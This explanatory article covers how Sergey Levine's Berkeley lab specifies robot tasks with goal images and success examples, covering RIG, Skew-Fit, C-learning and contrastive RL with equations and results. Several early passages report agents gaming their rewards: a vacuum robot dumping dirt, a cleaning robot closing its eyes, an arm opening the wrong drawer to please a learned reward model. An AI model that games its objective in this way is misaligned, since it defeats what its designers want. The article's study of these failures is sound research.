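# How Sergey Levine's Berkeley lab specifies robot tasks with goals and success examples

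## Why reward functions are hard to write, and what can replace them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a robot arm has no score, so an engineer has to write a reward function, a rule that calculates the reward at each step.

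From 2018 on, Sergey Levine's Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) at the University of California, Berkeley, and its collaborators developed methods that spare the user from writing a reward function. The user instead shows the robot what the world should look like at the end, with either a single goal state or a set of success examples (observations of the world with the task done, without the actions that led there). This is easier than programming, but it is less clear whether a picture specifies what the user wants better than a formula does, and the answer depends on the task.

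### Pushing a mug onto a coaster

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster. At each time step a camera supplies a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, which serves as the state. The action is a desired motion of the gripper. The policy is the learned rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes, in this case a neural network that takes in the image and puts out a motion. The mug starts somewhere different on each attempt, so no fixed sequence of motions would do. (Strictly, the image is only an observation of the state, since it omits whatever lies outside the frame. Robotics papers often treat the two as the same thing.)

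Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 at every step when the mug sits on the coaster and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.61 of an immediate one, so a policy that gets the mug there sooner scores higher.

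Many algorithms learn a Q-function, written Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted future reward after taking action a in state s. Given a good Q-function, the policy only has to pick the action with the highest value. The value of an action now should equal the reward it brings plus the discount factor γ times the value of the best action in the next state, and training adjusts the network until the two sides agree. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the right-hand side contains the network's own prediction for the next step.

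The recursion uses only a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed, regardless of which policy chose the action. The robot can therefore keep its old experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly while the policy changes. This is called off-policy learning, and it matters a lot on a physical robot because every new step takes real time. The mug task took about 6,200 steps, or 90 minutes.

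### Two difficulties with hand-written rewards

A reward such as "1 when the mug sits on the coaster" is hard to compute from a camera image, because the image consists of some 21,000 numbers and none of them is the mug's position. Engineers have got round this by writing a separate vision program or by adding instruments. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects and accelerometers for reading the state of a door. Each new task calls for new equipment. Learning directly from pixels was supposed to make a hand-built perception system unnecessary, but computing the reward in these ways requires one again. Robots can also exploit the extra sensors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes, among its examples of everyday failures, a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task.

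An easier option is to reward something the robot can already measure. Singh and colleagues tried this on a second task, draping a cloth over a box, with a reward based on the distance between the gripper and a target position. The gripper went straight to the target, but the cloth did not end up draped. The policy also had no camera input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Still, a reward based only on gripper position cannot distinguish a draped cloth from a crumpled one.

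Even when a simulator gives exact positions, a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is hard to learn from, because an untrained robot almost never succeeds. The usual fix is shaping, which adds terms that give partial credit for progress, but each term is another guess about what progress looks like. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier project on stacking one brick on another, whose cost function had five terms that each needed a careful weight.

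Guesses of this kind lead to the second difficulty, reward misspecification: behaviour that the designer did not want can maximise the reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method VICE, illustrates this with a vacuum robot that earns reward for picking up dirt, and so dumps dirt on the floor to pick it up again. The example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. It first appeared in a footnote to the 1995 chapter *Intelligent Agents*, where the agent brings in a fresh load of dirt each morning. A later edition moves the example into the main text and suggests rewarding a clean floor instead. Its general advice is to base the measure on what one wants in the environment, rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

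*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to set out the problem as a research agenda. It distinguishes two ways an objective can go wrong. In reward hacking, the agent finds an easy solution that maximises the formula but defeats its purpose. In a negative side effect, the formula covers the task but leaves out the rest of the room, so a robot rewarded for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. One of the paper's reward-hacking examples applies to the advice about clean floors: a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. "Clean floor" was the right quantity, but the robot had access only to images of the floor. A policy can maximise a reward computed from images by changing the images, so the two difficulties are hard to separate for a robot with a camera.

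Learned rewards have not removed the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores video of a robot against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the arm opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. On a physical arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the completion record.

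This happens because an attempt on the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores far higher than most failed attempts, which get nowhere. Training therefore turns some of those low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer openings. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

### Five ways to specify a task

A reward function is one of several things a person can hand over. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts many of them in a common framework, in which the person has picked one option from a set and options with higher reward are exponentially more likely picks. When someone compares two attempts A and B, the probability of preferring A is

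e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the attempts. A demonstration is a pick from all possible trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions. The framework even covers the hand-written reward function, as a "proxy reward" that the designer picked for the behaviour it seemed likely to produce. On this view a reward function is evidence of what somebody wants, just as a demonstration is, and it can be poor evidence.

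| Form | What the user supplies | What stays unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A number for every state and action | Anything the formula omits, which the agent may then change for free |
| Full demonstration | The states and actions of one performance | Which parts of the performance matter and which are habit |
| Preference comparison | Which of two attempts is better | Whether either attempt is good enough |
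| Single goal state | One observation of the finished task | Which details matter; route, side effects and cost |
| Set of success examples | Several observations of the finished task | How reliably each one counts as success; route, side effects and cost |

Demonstrations carry the most information about how to do a task. Fu and colleagues contrast them with examples of the outcome, which show only what the outcome is. But demonstrations are laborious, since the user has to guide the arm by hand or operate it remotely. The user also has to be able to do the task with the robot's body. Success examples don't require this. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a person with two arms can produce a success example for a one-armed robot, or find one on the internet.

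Comparisons can also capture how the robot does a task, because a user can rank an attempt lower for spilling coffee on the table. But the formula above depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either attempt succeeded, and early in training both usually fail. Learning from comparisons has also taken many labels. Singh and colleagues cite about a thousand comparisons for earlier work in simulation, while their own robot runs needed 25 to 75 yes-or-no labels. The tasks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

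A set of success examples improves on a single goal state by showing what may vary. If the task is to put a book on a shelf with two free slots, one photograph limits the robot to one slot, while photographs of both let it use whichever is nearer. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a single success example is equivalent to a goal state. They also identify an ambiguity that more examples do not resolve, which is that the examples don't show how often the person tried for each outcome. Someone who tidies things onto a shelf at eye level will supply mostly pictures of that shelf. A robot that works mostly near the floor may then treat that shelf as the better outcome, when the person merely found it convenient.

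### What a goal state leaves open

Goal states and success examples both follow the textbook's advice, since they describe the environment without prescribing the robot's behaviour. They remove the original vacuum robot's incentive to dump dirt and collect it again, because doing so gains nothing when the target is a picture of a clean floor. But the robot could still match the picture by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

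A goal image fixes where the mug ends up but not the path it takes, so the arm may scrape it across a sheet of paper on the way. Only some side effects are detected. If the robot knocks over a vase that stands in the goal image, the final view no longer matches, and a method that compares whole images will detect the difference. It will not detect damage to a vase outside the frame, or to anything that the robot breaks and hides. Comparing whole images also requires a match on things the user never cared about, such as the shadows or the resting position of the arm. Nothing in this setup accounts for the effort a task takes, except that the discount factor favours speed, which if anything encourages a rougher push.

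Some tasks can't be specified by a photo of the final state. Carrying a full cup without spilling, for example, depends on the whole trip, not just where the cup ends up. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that not every task amounts to reaching a goal state, but say that a wide range of tasks do.

### Goals as an input, and goal relabelling

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy for many goals, since training a separate policy for each goal image would be wasteful. The policy takes the goal g as an input along with the state and chooses actions to reach it. The Q-function also takes g as an input and becomes Q(s, a, g), the expected discounted future reward when g is the goal. After training, the user can pick a goal without training the policy further.

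Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an early algorithm for goals that change from moment to moment, and found that it learned faster than ordinary Q-learning in a synthetic test domain. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, credit that paper with goal relabelling for problems small enough to tabulate, and hindsight experience replay with extending it to continuous ones. Relabelling means reusing stored experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. Suppose the arm was meant to push the mug to the coaster but left it ten centimetres short. The attempt gets no reward for that goal, but it would have been a complete success if the goal had been the spot where the mug stopped. The algorithm therefore replaces the stored goal with the state the robot reached, recomputes the reward and trains on both versions.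 This is valid because the goal influenced the arm's motions but not how the mug responded to them. It requires off-policy learning, since a policy aiming at the new goal would have acted differently.

Andrychowicz and colleagues show the effect on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised that to 50. A 50-bit row has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so random actions would almost never produce a success to learn from.

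Relabelling makes learning more efficient, but someone still has to supply a test of whether a state satisfies a goal. In the robot experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the goal was a set of coordinates, and the test checked whether the object was within a fixed distance of them, using positions read from the simulator. This test is a small hand-written reward function, and it needs position measurements that a camera does not provide.

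### Who did the work

Two overlapping groups then took up the problem. In the first, Nair and colleagues built RIG, which practises reaching goal images that it generates itself, and Pong and colleagues followed it with Skew-Fit. VICE and its extension VICE-RAQ, the system that learned the mug task, train a network to distinguish successful states from others. They use the output of this network, called a success classifier, as the reward. Every author on these four papers was at Berkeley.

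Benjamin Eysenbach, then at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, led the second group of papers, all co-authored by Levine and Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) recast goal-reaching as predicting which states a policy will visit later, and RCE (2021) applied a similar idea to success examples. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) then simplified the approach for goals. RIG was the first of the goal-reaching methods. Hindsight experience replay had relied on the simulator to measure how close the robot was to its goal, so RIG first needed a way to measure this from images alone.

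## Practising on self-chosen goal images: RIG and Skew-Fit

The simplest way to measure how close a robot is to a goal image is to sum the squared pixel differences between that image and the current camera image, but this makes a poor reward. Suppose a dark puck lies on a plain table and the goal image shows it somewhere else. As long as the two positions don't overlap, the pixel difference is the same at 5 centimetres as at 50, so the reward doesn't increase as the robot brings the puck closer. The arm also covers far more pixels than the puck, so matching the arm's pose in the goal image can increase the reward more than moving the puck.

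RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), by Nair and colleagues, compares compressed versions of the images instead. The robot makes up its own goals and practises reaching them, to prepare for goal images that the user supplies only after training.

### Compressing the images

RIG compresses images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image s into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an image. The possible values of z make up the latent space. Training maximises

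E[log p(s | z)] − β · D_KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the original image from z. In the second, q(z | s) is the encoder's distribution, p(z) is a standard bell curve in each dimension, and D_KL measures how far q(z | s) departs from p(z). The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

With the first term alone, the encoder could scatter images anywhere in the latent space, and most points between them would decode to nonsense. The second term packs the images together around the origin, so a random draw from the bell curve usually decodes to a plausible picture. RIG gets its imagined goals from such draws, but the encoded images never match the bell curve exactly, so in practice it fits a new Gaussian to them and draws from that.

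### How RIG trains

1. A simple exploration policy moves the arm while the camera collects images. Nair and colleagues used 100 images for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for their other simulated tasks.
2. The VAE trains on these images.
3. At the start of each attempt, RIG draws a latent goal z_g. The policy takes in this goal and the encoding of the current image, and puts out an action.
4. Each step goes into the replay buffer together with its goal.
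5. When RIG trains on a stored step, it replaces the goal half of the time with a fresh draw from the latent space. The buffer also holds copies of each step with goals relabelled as in hindsight experience replay.
6. RIG computes the reward as r = −‖z′ − z_g‖, where z′ encodes the image after the action, and updates the Q-function and the policy.
7. From time to time the VAE trains further on the new images, because a better policy reaches states that the first exploration never produced.

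Drawing fresh goals in step 5 gets more use out of each movement of the robot. Hindsight replay can pair a movement only with goals from the same attempt, but RIG can pair it with any latent goal because it can compute the reward without an image of the goal. In simulated pushing, the robot learned much better with a mix of both kinds of relabelling than with either one alone.

On a physical arm, RIG learned to reach target positions after about 10,000 samples, or an hour of interaction, and to push a puck after about 25,000. Over 15 test pushes, the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight experience replay. That baseline had no object positions and had to use pixel distance as its reward, so the gap mostly reflects the poor reward and doesn't count against hindsight replay with proper measurements. The researchers measured these distances by hand.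 During training, they could track progress on the pushing task only through the latent distance itself.

In simulation, Nair and colleagues made a stricter comparison, between RIG and an agent that received the true positions of all objects for both its observations and its reward. RIG came close to this agent on most tasks and did better at pushing two pucks. Nair and colleagues think the position-based reward probably had local minima, which are arrangements where every small movement lowers the reward although the goal is still far away. If so, the hand-written reward misled the agent even though it used exact positions.

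RIG also tested a reward with a better theoretical justification. The encoder gives a variance for each latent dimension, and dividing by these variances turns the distance into a measure of how probable the goal is given the current image. Plain distance worked much better, probably because some variances are tiny and dividing by them produces enormous rewards that make learning unstable.

### What latent distance counts

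The VAE is trained to reconstruct the whole image, so its latent space represents the arm, the background and the lighting as well as the puck. Distance in that space is therefore a proxy for how far the robot is from what the user wants, and the policy can reduce it in unwanted ways.

In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) observed this in simulation. They tested Skew-Fit, RIG's successor, which also computes its reward from a VAE of the whole scene. In two pushing tasks with barriers on the table, they gave it goal images in which the arm and the puck were in different places. The policy moved the arm to its position in the image and neglected the puck. The reward was misspecified in the same way as one based on pixel distance, because compression had made the distance smoother but had not removed the arm from it.

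ROLL removes everything except the movable objects from both images before measuring the distance. It subtracts the static background and uses a second network to mask the robot. This distance tracked the object's true distance from its goal much more closely, and ROLL clearly beat Skew-Fit on four of five tasks, with the two about equal on door opening. But the improvement depends on a hand-built assumption that the user cares about objects and never about the arm. This reward could not express RIG's own reaching task, where the goal is an arm position.

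### Goals that the scene does not allow

RIG also assumes that the robot can reach any imagined goal from wherever it is. That is reasonable with one puck on one table. If the objects change between attempts, RIG may generate a goal image of a red puck in the corner when only a blue one is present, and practising that goal wastes time.

*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) fixed this by giving the VAE the first image of each attempt as context. Training penalises the encoder for information in z but not for information in the context, so the encoder does best by using z only for what changes and leaving what stays constant, such as the puck's colour, to the context. The robot then keeps the context and draws a new z, which gives a goal with the same puck in a different place. In a simulation with randomly coloured pucks, plain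 RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while the contextual version came close to the performance of an agent with access to true positions.

The results on a physical robot were weaker. After about three hours of data with 20 objects, the median distance from the goal was 14.0 cm for the contextual version and 17.1 cm for RIG, but each had only ten trials and the results varied widely. The contextual version had a clearer advantage when distance was measured in the camera image (57 pixels against 94, over 40 trials each). Still, 14 cm is a large error for a pushing task, so choosing feasible goals was evidently not the only difficulty with varied objects.

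### Skew-Fit: practising what is rare

Even a feasible goal may teach the robot little. RIG draws goals that resemble its past experience, and an untrained robot has mostly seen the starting position. If random motions almost never open a door, nearly all the imagined goals show it closed, and the robot mainly learns to leave it closed.

Pong and colleagues start from a formal statement of what practice should achieve. Let G be the goal and S the state in which the attempt ends. Skew-Fit aims to maximise

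H(G) − H(G | S)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. H(G) is largest when the robot sets itself every possible goal equally often. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about which goal the robot was pursuing, once one knows where it ended up, and it falls to zero if the robot always reaches its goal. Neither term is enough by itself. A robot with a single easy goal has no uncertainty in the second term, but it also has no variety in the first. Ordinary goal-conditioned training takes care of the second term, so Skew-Fit's contribution is a way to raise the first.

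The obvious answer would be to draw goals uniformly from all possible images. But nobody has a list of the images that this camera could produce in this room, and an array of random pixels is almost never one of them. Skew-Fit therefore works from states that the robot has visited and gives the rare ones more weight. If q(s) is the density that the VAE currently assigns to state s, the weight is

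w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0.

Suppose the door is closed in 90% of the visited states and open in 10%, and the VAE has these frequencies right. At α = −1, Skew-Fit divides each share by itself (0.9/0.9 and 0.1/0.1), so half the new goals show a closed door and half an open one. At α = −0.5, the shares become √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32, a ratio of three to one, so 75% of the goals show a closed door. The VAE then trains on the reweighted states, the robot practises the new goals, and the cycle repeats. If the robot reaches every goal it sets, the second round at α = −0.5 gives about 63% closed and 37% open, and the third gives 57% and 43%.

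An α closer to 0 is slower but safer when the VAE's density estimates are unreliable, because dividing by a badly underestimated density gives a state far too much weight. Still, α = −1 worked well in the experiments.

Pong and colleagues prove that repeating this process makes the distribution of goals converge to uniform over all valid states, even when the valid states aren't known beforehand. The proof assumes unlimited samples in each round, a bounded set of states and a policy with some chance of ending up in any of them. It also assumes that small changes in the distribution of goals cause only small changes in the result. If the VAE's log densities correlate positively with the true ones, some range of α below zero is sure to increase the entropy, even if the VAE is inaccurate.

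The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the policy's final states are at least as varied as its goals. A policy that ignored its goals and stayed put would violate this assumption, and a robot at the start of training behaves much like this. The theorem therefore covers the choice of goals, but only experiments can show whether the robot learns to reach them.

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ball. With Skew-Fit, the arm lifted the ball more often as training went on, while with most other methods the rate stayed about the same. The rate rose with Skew-Fit because, after lifting the ball a few times by chance, the arm began to set itself goals with the ball in the air.

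The researchers tested both methods on a physical robot that had to learn to open a door to a given angle, with no goal images from the user during training. After every seven and a half minutes of practice, they tried five goals and judged by eye whether the door had ended up at the right angle. RIG began to open the door only after five hours. Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and reached a 95% success rate after five and a half. Both methods used the same learned reward, so the difference comes from what the robot practised. Uniform practice also has a drawback, since a robot that tries to reach every state will practise the ones its user would never ask for.

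### From goal images to language

With RIG and Skew-Fit, the user no longer has to supply goal images during training, but still has to supply one afterwards to specify a task. Someone may have to tidy a table, for example, to get a photo of it tidy. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot manipulation, describes goal images as hard to obtain and prone to specifying too much or too little. The book and the two free slots are an example of specifying too much.

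Nair and colleagues had already suggested language as an extension of RIG. Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020) built one in simulation in *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*. One policy turned instructions, such as moving the blue puck onto a landmark, into latent goals, and another, trained with RIG and Skew-Fit, pursued them. Although RIG had removed the need for a hand-written reward, the first policy needed one, which the simulator computed from the distance between each object and where the instruction required it to be.

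Levine's group instead used goal images mainly as training data that is easy to collect. With relabelling, any recording of a robot can train a policy to reach goal images, whereas instructions have to come from a person. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, Myers, He and colleagues (2023) combined 47,000 recordings without instructions and 7,000 with them. Their method, GRIF, trains the encoding of an instruction to match the encoding of the change between the first and last images, since people usually say what should change rather than describe the whole scene. On 15 new instructions, a policy trained only on the recordings with instructions failed every time, while GRIF had the best results of the methods compared. GRIF imitates recorded actions, so it doesn't need latent distance as a reward.

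More recent policies accept both language and goal images. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy to follow either, and neither was consistently better. The robot closed a drawer in 60% of trials when given a sentence and in all of them when given an image, but it took an item out of a drawer in 60% of trials with a sentence and only 40% with an image. With so few trials, these differences are only suggestive. For navigation, *OmniVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on coordinates, images and language, separately and in combination. Outside Levine's group, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also uses a goal image, adding it to the language instruction to show the desired arrangement of the scene.

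In some of the newest systems, the user gives an instruction and a model makes the picture. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Levine, describes a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. A separate image generator takes the current camera views and an instruction such as "open the fridge door", and draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later. It draws a new picture at least every four seconds, and the robot model chooses actions to match. The pictures supply details missing from the instruction, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

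How much generated goal images help depends on the task. Ai and colleagues found them critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge but its training data showed only the reverse. They also helped with unusual instructions and with folding shirts on a type of robot for which there was no folding data. On short new tasks, such as wiping headphones, language alone worked about as well. The user no longer has to find a goal image, but the robot now depends on the generated image matching what the user meant.

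Pictures and sentences about the outcome don't specify how well the robot should do the job. For π0.7, human annotators scored the quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The robot's prompt then specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues left this information out, the model did worse on every task in the comparison. On laundry folding, adding more recordings of lower quality could make the model without the labels worse, while the model with them kept improving.

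## Reaching goals by predicting future states: C-learning and contrastive RL

RIG's latent distance measures how alike two images look, which is only loosely related to how hard it is to get from one to the other. A puck on the wrong side of a barrier can look close to its goal and still be many steps away. Rewarding the robot only for reaching the exact goal state would remove the need to choose a distance. Eysenbach and colleagues begin the C-learning paper by explaining why this fails.

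Suppose the puck should stop exactly 20 cm from the edge of the table. If positions vary continuously and the robot's motions are slightly random, the puck may stop at 20.1 cm or 19.9998 cm, but the probability that it stops at exactly 20 cm is zero. The expected reward is therefore zero under every policy. The true Q-function is zero everywhere, so every action has the same value.

With hindsight relabelling, the network sees plenty of rewards and learns values above zero, but Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what such a Q-function measures. The values can't be the expected reward, which is zero. They also can't be probability densities. If the episode ends on arrival with a reward of 1, the learned values lie between 0 and 1, whereas a density has no upper limit. For example, a density spread over an interval half a unit long averages 2. Counting any state within a fixed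 distance of the goal as a success solves the mathematical problem, but someone has to choose the distance.

### The future-state distribution

C-learning replaces the reward with a prediction of which states the policy will visit later. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The future-state distribution is

p₊(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [p₁(s₊ | s, a) + γ p₂(s₊ | s, a) + γ² p₃(s₊ | s, a) + …]

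where p₁ is the distribution of the state one step later, p₂ two steps later, and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. At γ = 0.99, the next state has a weight of 1%, the one after it 0.99%, and the average look-ahead is 100 steps. One can also picture stopping the robot at a random moment, with a 1% chance at each step, and noting where it is.

When states are continuous, p₊ is a density, so it can be positive at the goal even though the probability of reaching it exactly is zero. Reaching a goal then means choosing actions that maximize this density at the goal, a definition that uses no reward or distance.

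### Turning a classifier into a probability

It is hard to estimate a density over states with many dimensions, so C-learning trains a classifier instead. The classifier takes in a state, an action and a candidate state s₊, and puts out the probability C that s₊ came from the future of that state and action rather than from the stored data at random. When the robot's own policy has collected the data, the training examples are easy to make:

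1. Pick a state and action from a recorded attempt.
2. Draw a number of steps at random, with the weights given above, and take the state that many steps later in the same attempt. Label it "future".
3. Take another state at random from all the recordings. Label it "random".

With equal numbers of both labels, the best possible classifier puts out

C = p₊(s₊ | s, a) / (p₊(s₊ | s, a) + p(s₊))

where p(s₊) is how common the state is in the recordings overall. Rearranging gives

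p₊(s₊ | s, a) = C / (1 − C) · p(s₊)

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 for an action and a goal. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the action makes the goal four times as likely as usual. If the goal makes up 5% of visited states, its future probability is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If the classifier outputs 0.5 for another action, the odds are 1 and the future probability is the usual 5%, so the robot should prefer the first action. The 5% is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice and C-learning never has to estimate it.

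### Learning from another policy's experience

This recipe predicts the future only under the policy that made the recordings. To use old experience, C-learning relies on the fact that a future state is either the next state or lies in the future of the next state:

p₊(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(s′ = s₊ | s, a) + γ · E[p₊(s₊ | s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. The recordings contain s′, but not where the current policy would go from it. C-learning fills this gap with random states, each weighted by the classifier's own odds one step later:

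w = C(s′, a′, s₊) / (1 − C(s′, a′, s₊))

Training then maximises the average of

(1 − γ) log C(s, a, s′) + γ w log C(s, a, s₊) + log(1 − C(s, a, s₊))

The next state counts as a "future" example with weight 1 − γ. Each random state counts as a "random" example with weight 1 and as a "future" example with weight γw. The update holds w fixed, just as ordinary bootstrapping holds the prediction for the next step fixed.

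If the odds at the next state are 4 and γ = 0.99, the random state has a weight of 3.96 as "future" and 1 as "random". Those two terms alone push the output towards 3.96/4.96, or about 0.798, which is slightly below the 0.8 at the next state because the goal is one step further away. The estimate spreads backwards from the goal, much as rewards do in Q-learning. The policy takes the random state s₊ as its goal and learns to choose the actions with the highest output.

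### Testing the predictions

Eysenbach and colleagues compared C-learning with Q-learning plus relabelling in a small continuous grid world where they could measure the true future-state distribution. On data from the policy itself, Q-learning's error was more than three times C-learning's. On data from a different policy, the setting that matters more for robots, C-learning's error was only 14% lower.

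The comparison also showed that, as expected, Q-learning's predictions consistently summed to less than 1. A proper distribution sums to 1, as C-learning's predictions did.

The other prediction was about the relabelling ratio, the share of relabelled goals that are random states rather than the next state. Earlier work had found that results depend heavily on this ratio and had tuned it by trial and error. In the C-learning loss, next states have a total weight of 1 − γ. Random states have a weight of 1 + γw, which averages 1 + γ because w averages 1. The share of random states is therefore (1 + γ)/2, or 99.5% at γ = 0.99. The best ratio for Q-learning in the experiment almost exactly matched this formula. In a maze task, a well-chosen ratio halved the final distance to the goal. C-learning doesn't require choosing a ratio, and it was more accurate than Q-learning even when Q-learning used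 its best ratio.

In simulation, C-learning matched the best earlier methods on simpler robot tasks and clearly beat them at moving objects with an arm, where it learned to adjust its grip. For pushing and opening a drawer, it worked better when combined with the simpler version that takes future states directly from the recordings.

### Contrastive RL

Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching items similar representations and mismatched ones different representations. Eysenbach and colleagues realised in 2022 that C-learning was already doing this, with a state and action as one item and a future state as the other. Their contrastive RL uses two networks. One turns the state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and the other turns the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The score is their inner product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

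f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Contrastive RL draws a batch of N state-action pairs, each with a state from its own future. It trains a score to be high when a pair is matched with its own future state and low when it is matched with another pair's, so each batch provides N matches and N² − N mismatches. It takes the future states directly from the recordings and does not bootstrap.

The score plays the same role as the log of the classifier's odds, and with perfect training it equals

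f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the future-state probability. In the earlier example this is log 4, or about 1.39.

This score acts as a Q-function without a supplied reward. If the reward at each step were proportional to the probability density of reaching the goal on the next step, the discounted sum of rewards would be exactly the future-state probability, so p(g | s, a) is the Q-function for that reward. The score is the logarithm of this Q-function minus log p(g). Since log p(g) is the same for every action, the policy only has to pick the action with the highest score. The whole algorithm now consists of relabelling, which began as an addition to Q-learning.

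Dropping the bootstrapping has a drawback, because contrastive RL pools recordings of attempts at many different goals. Its score reflects how often the robot ended up at g, whatever it was trying to do, while bootstrapped C-learning estimates how likely the robot is to reach g when g is its goal.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training improves the policy, up to an error term, but only under strong assumptions. States and actions must be few enough to list in a table, and the score must be perfect. The method must also discard recordings whose probability would have differed by more than a fraction ε if the robot had been pursuing the goal it actually reached. The error term is 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99. Because the quantity being improved is a probability and can't exceed 1, the guarantee is only meaningful if ε is below about half a percent. In practice this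 filter could make results worse, and the main experiments left it out, so the case for contrastive RL is mostly empirical.

### Results from images and from fixed datasets

On the three hardest simulated tasks with camera images, contrastive RL outperformed hindsight replay, imitation of relabelled recordings and a model-based method. It succeeded less than 50% of the time at pushing an object with one of the arms and at moving an object between bins, but the other three methods made no progress on either task. Adding an autoencoder to hindsight replay, or training it on randomly altered copies of the images, helped on some tasks, but contrastive RL still did better. Contrastive RL has no decoder to reproduce images, so its representations only need to keep what helps predict the future.

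Eysenbach and colleagues also tested contrastive RL offline, training on a fixed dataset with no further practice. They used the AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal, and added a term to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Contrastive RL had the best results on five of the six tasks. On one of the two largest mazes (large-diverse), it scored 54.1, compared with 47.5 for implicit Q-learning (IQL), a leading method that bootstraps. On the medium mazes, its lead was only one or two points. IQL did no goal relabelling, so contrastive RL's advantage over it could come from the relabelling rather than the loss.

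Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) later tuned six goal-reaching methods themselves for the *OGBench* benchmark, including a version of IQL with relabelled goals. On the same large-diverse maze, this version scored 64 and contrastive RL scored 79, so relabelling alone did not close the gap. HIQL, a hierarchical version that picks intermediate goals, scored 87.

OGBench itself has 85 datasets across eight kinds of simulated environment, and contrastive RL did very well on some and very badly on others.

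| Task (success rate, %) | Contrastive RL | IQL with goals | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze, long recordings | 83 | 34 | 91 |
| Large ant maze, short recordings | 11 | 7 | 67 |
| Giant ant maze from images | 47 | 0 | 6 |
| Ant maze with random teleporters | 53 | 35 | 42 |
| Moving one cube with an arm | 19 | 68 | 15 |
| Pressing buttons to solve a 3×3 puzzle | 3 | 95 | 12 |

Contrastive RL coped well with images and with chance events. The teleporters send the robot to a random exit, which is sometimes a dead end, and contrastive RL counts how often each outcome happened. It did badly when no single recording led from the start to the goal and the robot had to join several together. If the goal never follows the starting state in a recording, contrastive RL is trained on the two only as a mismatched pair. Bootstrapping can in principle connect them through an intermediate state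 that the recordings share, but the 7% for IQL shows that it often doesn't.

### Deeper networks and a single goal

Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive RL with up to 1,024 layers. With 64 layers instead of 4, a simulated humanoid spent 649 of 1,000 steps near its goal, up from about 13. On a task where an arm pushes an object, the figure rose from 308 to 762. The deeper version beat all other methods on eight of ten tasks. Standard Q-learning methods gained nothing from more than four layers.

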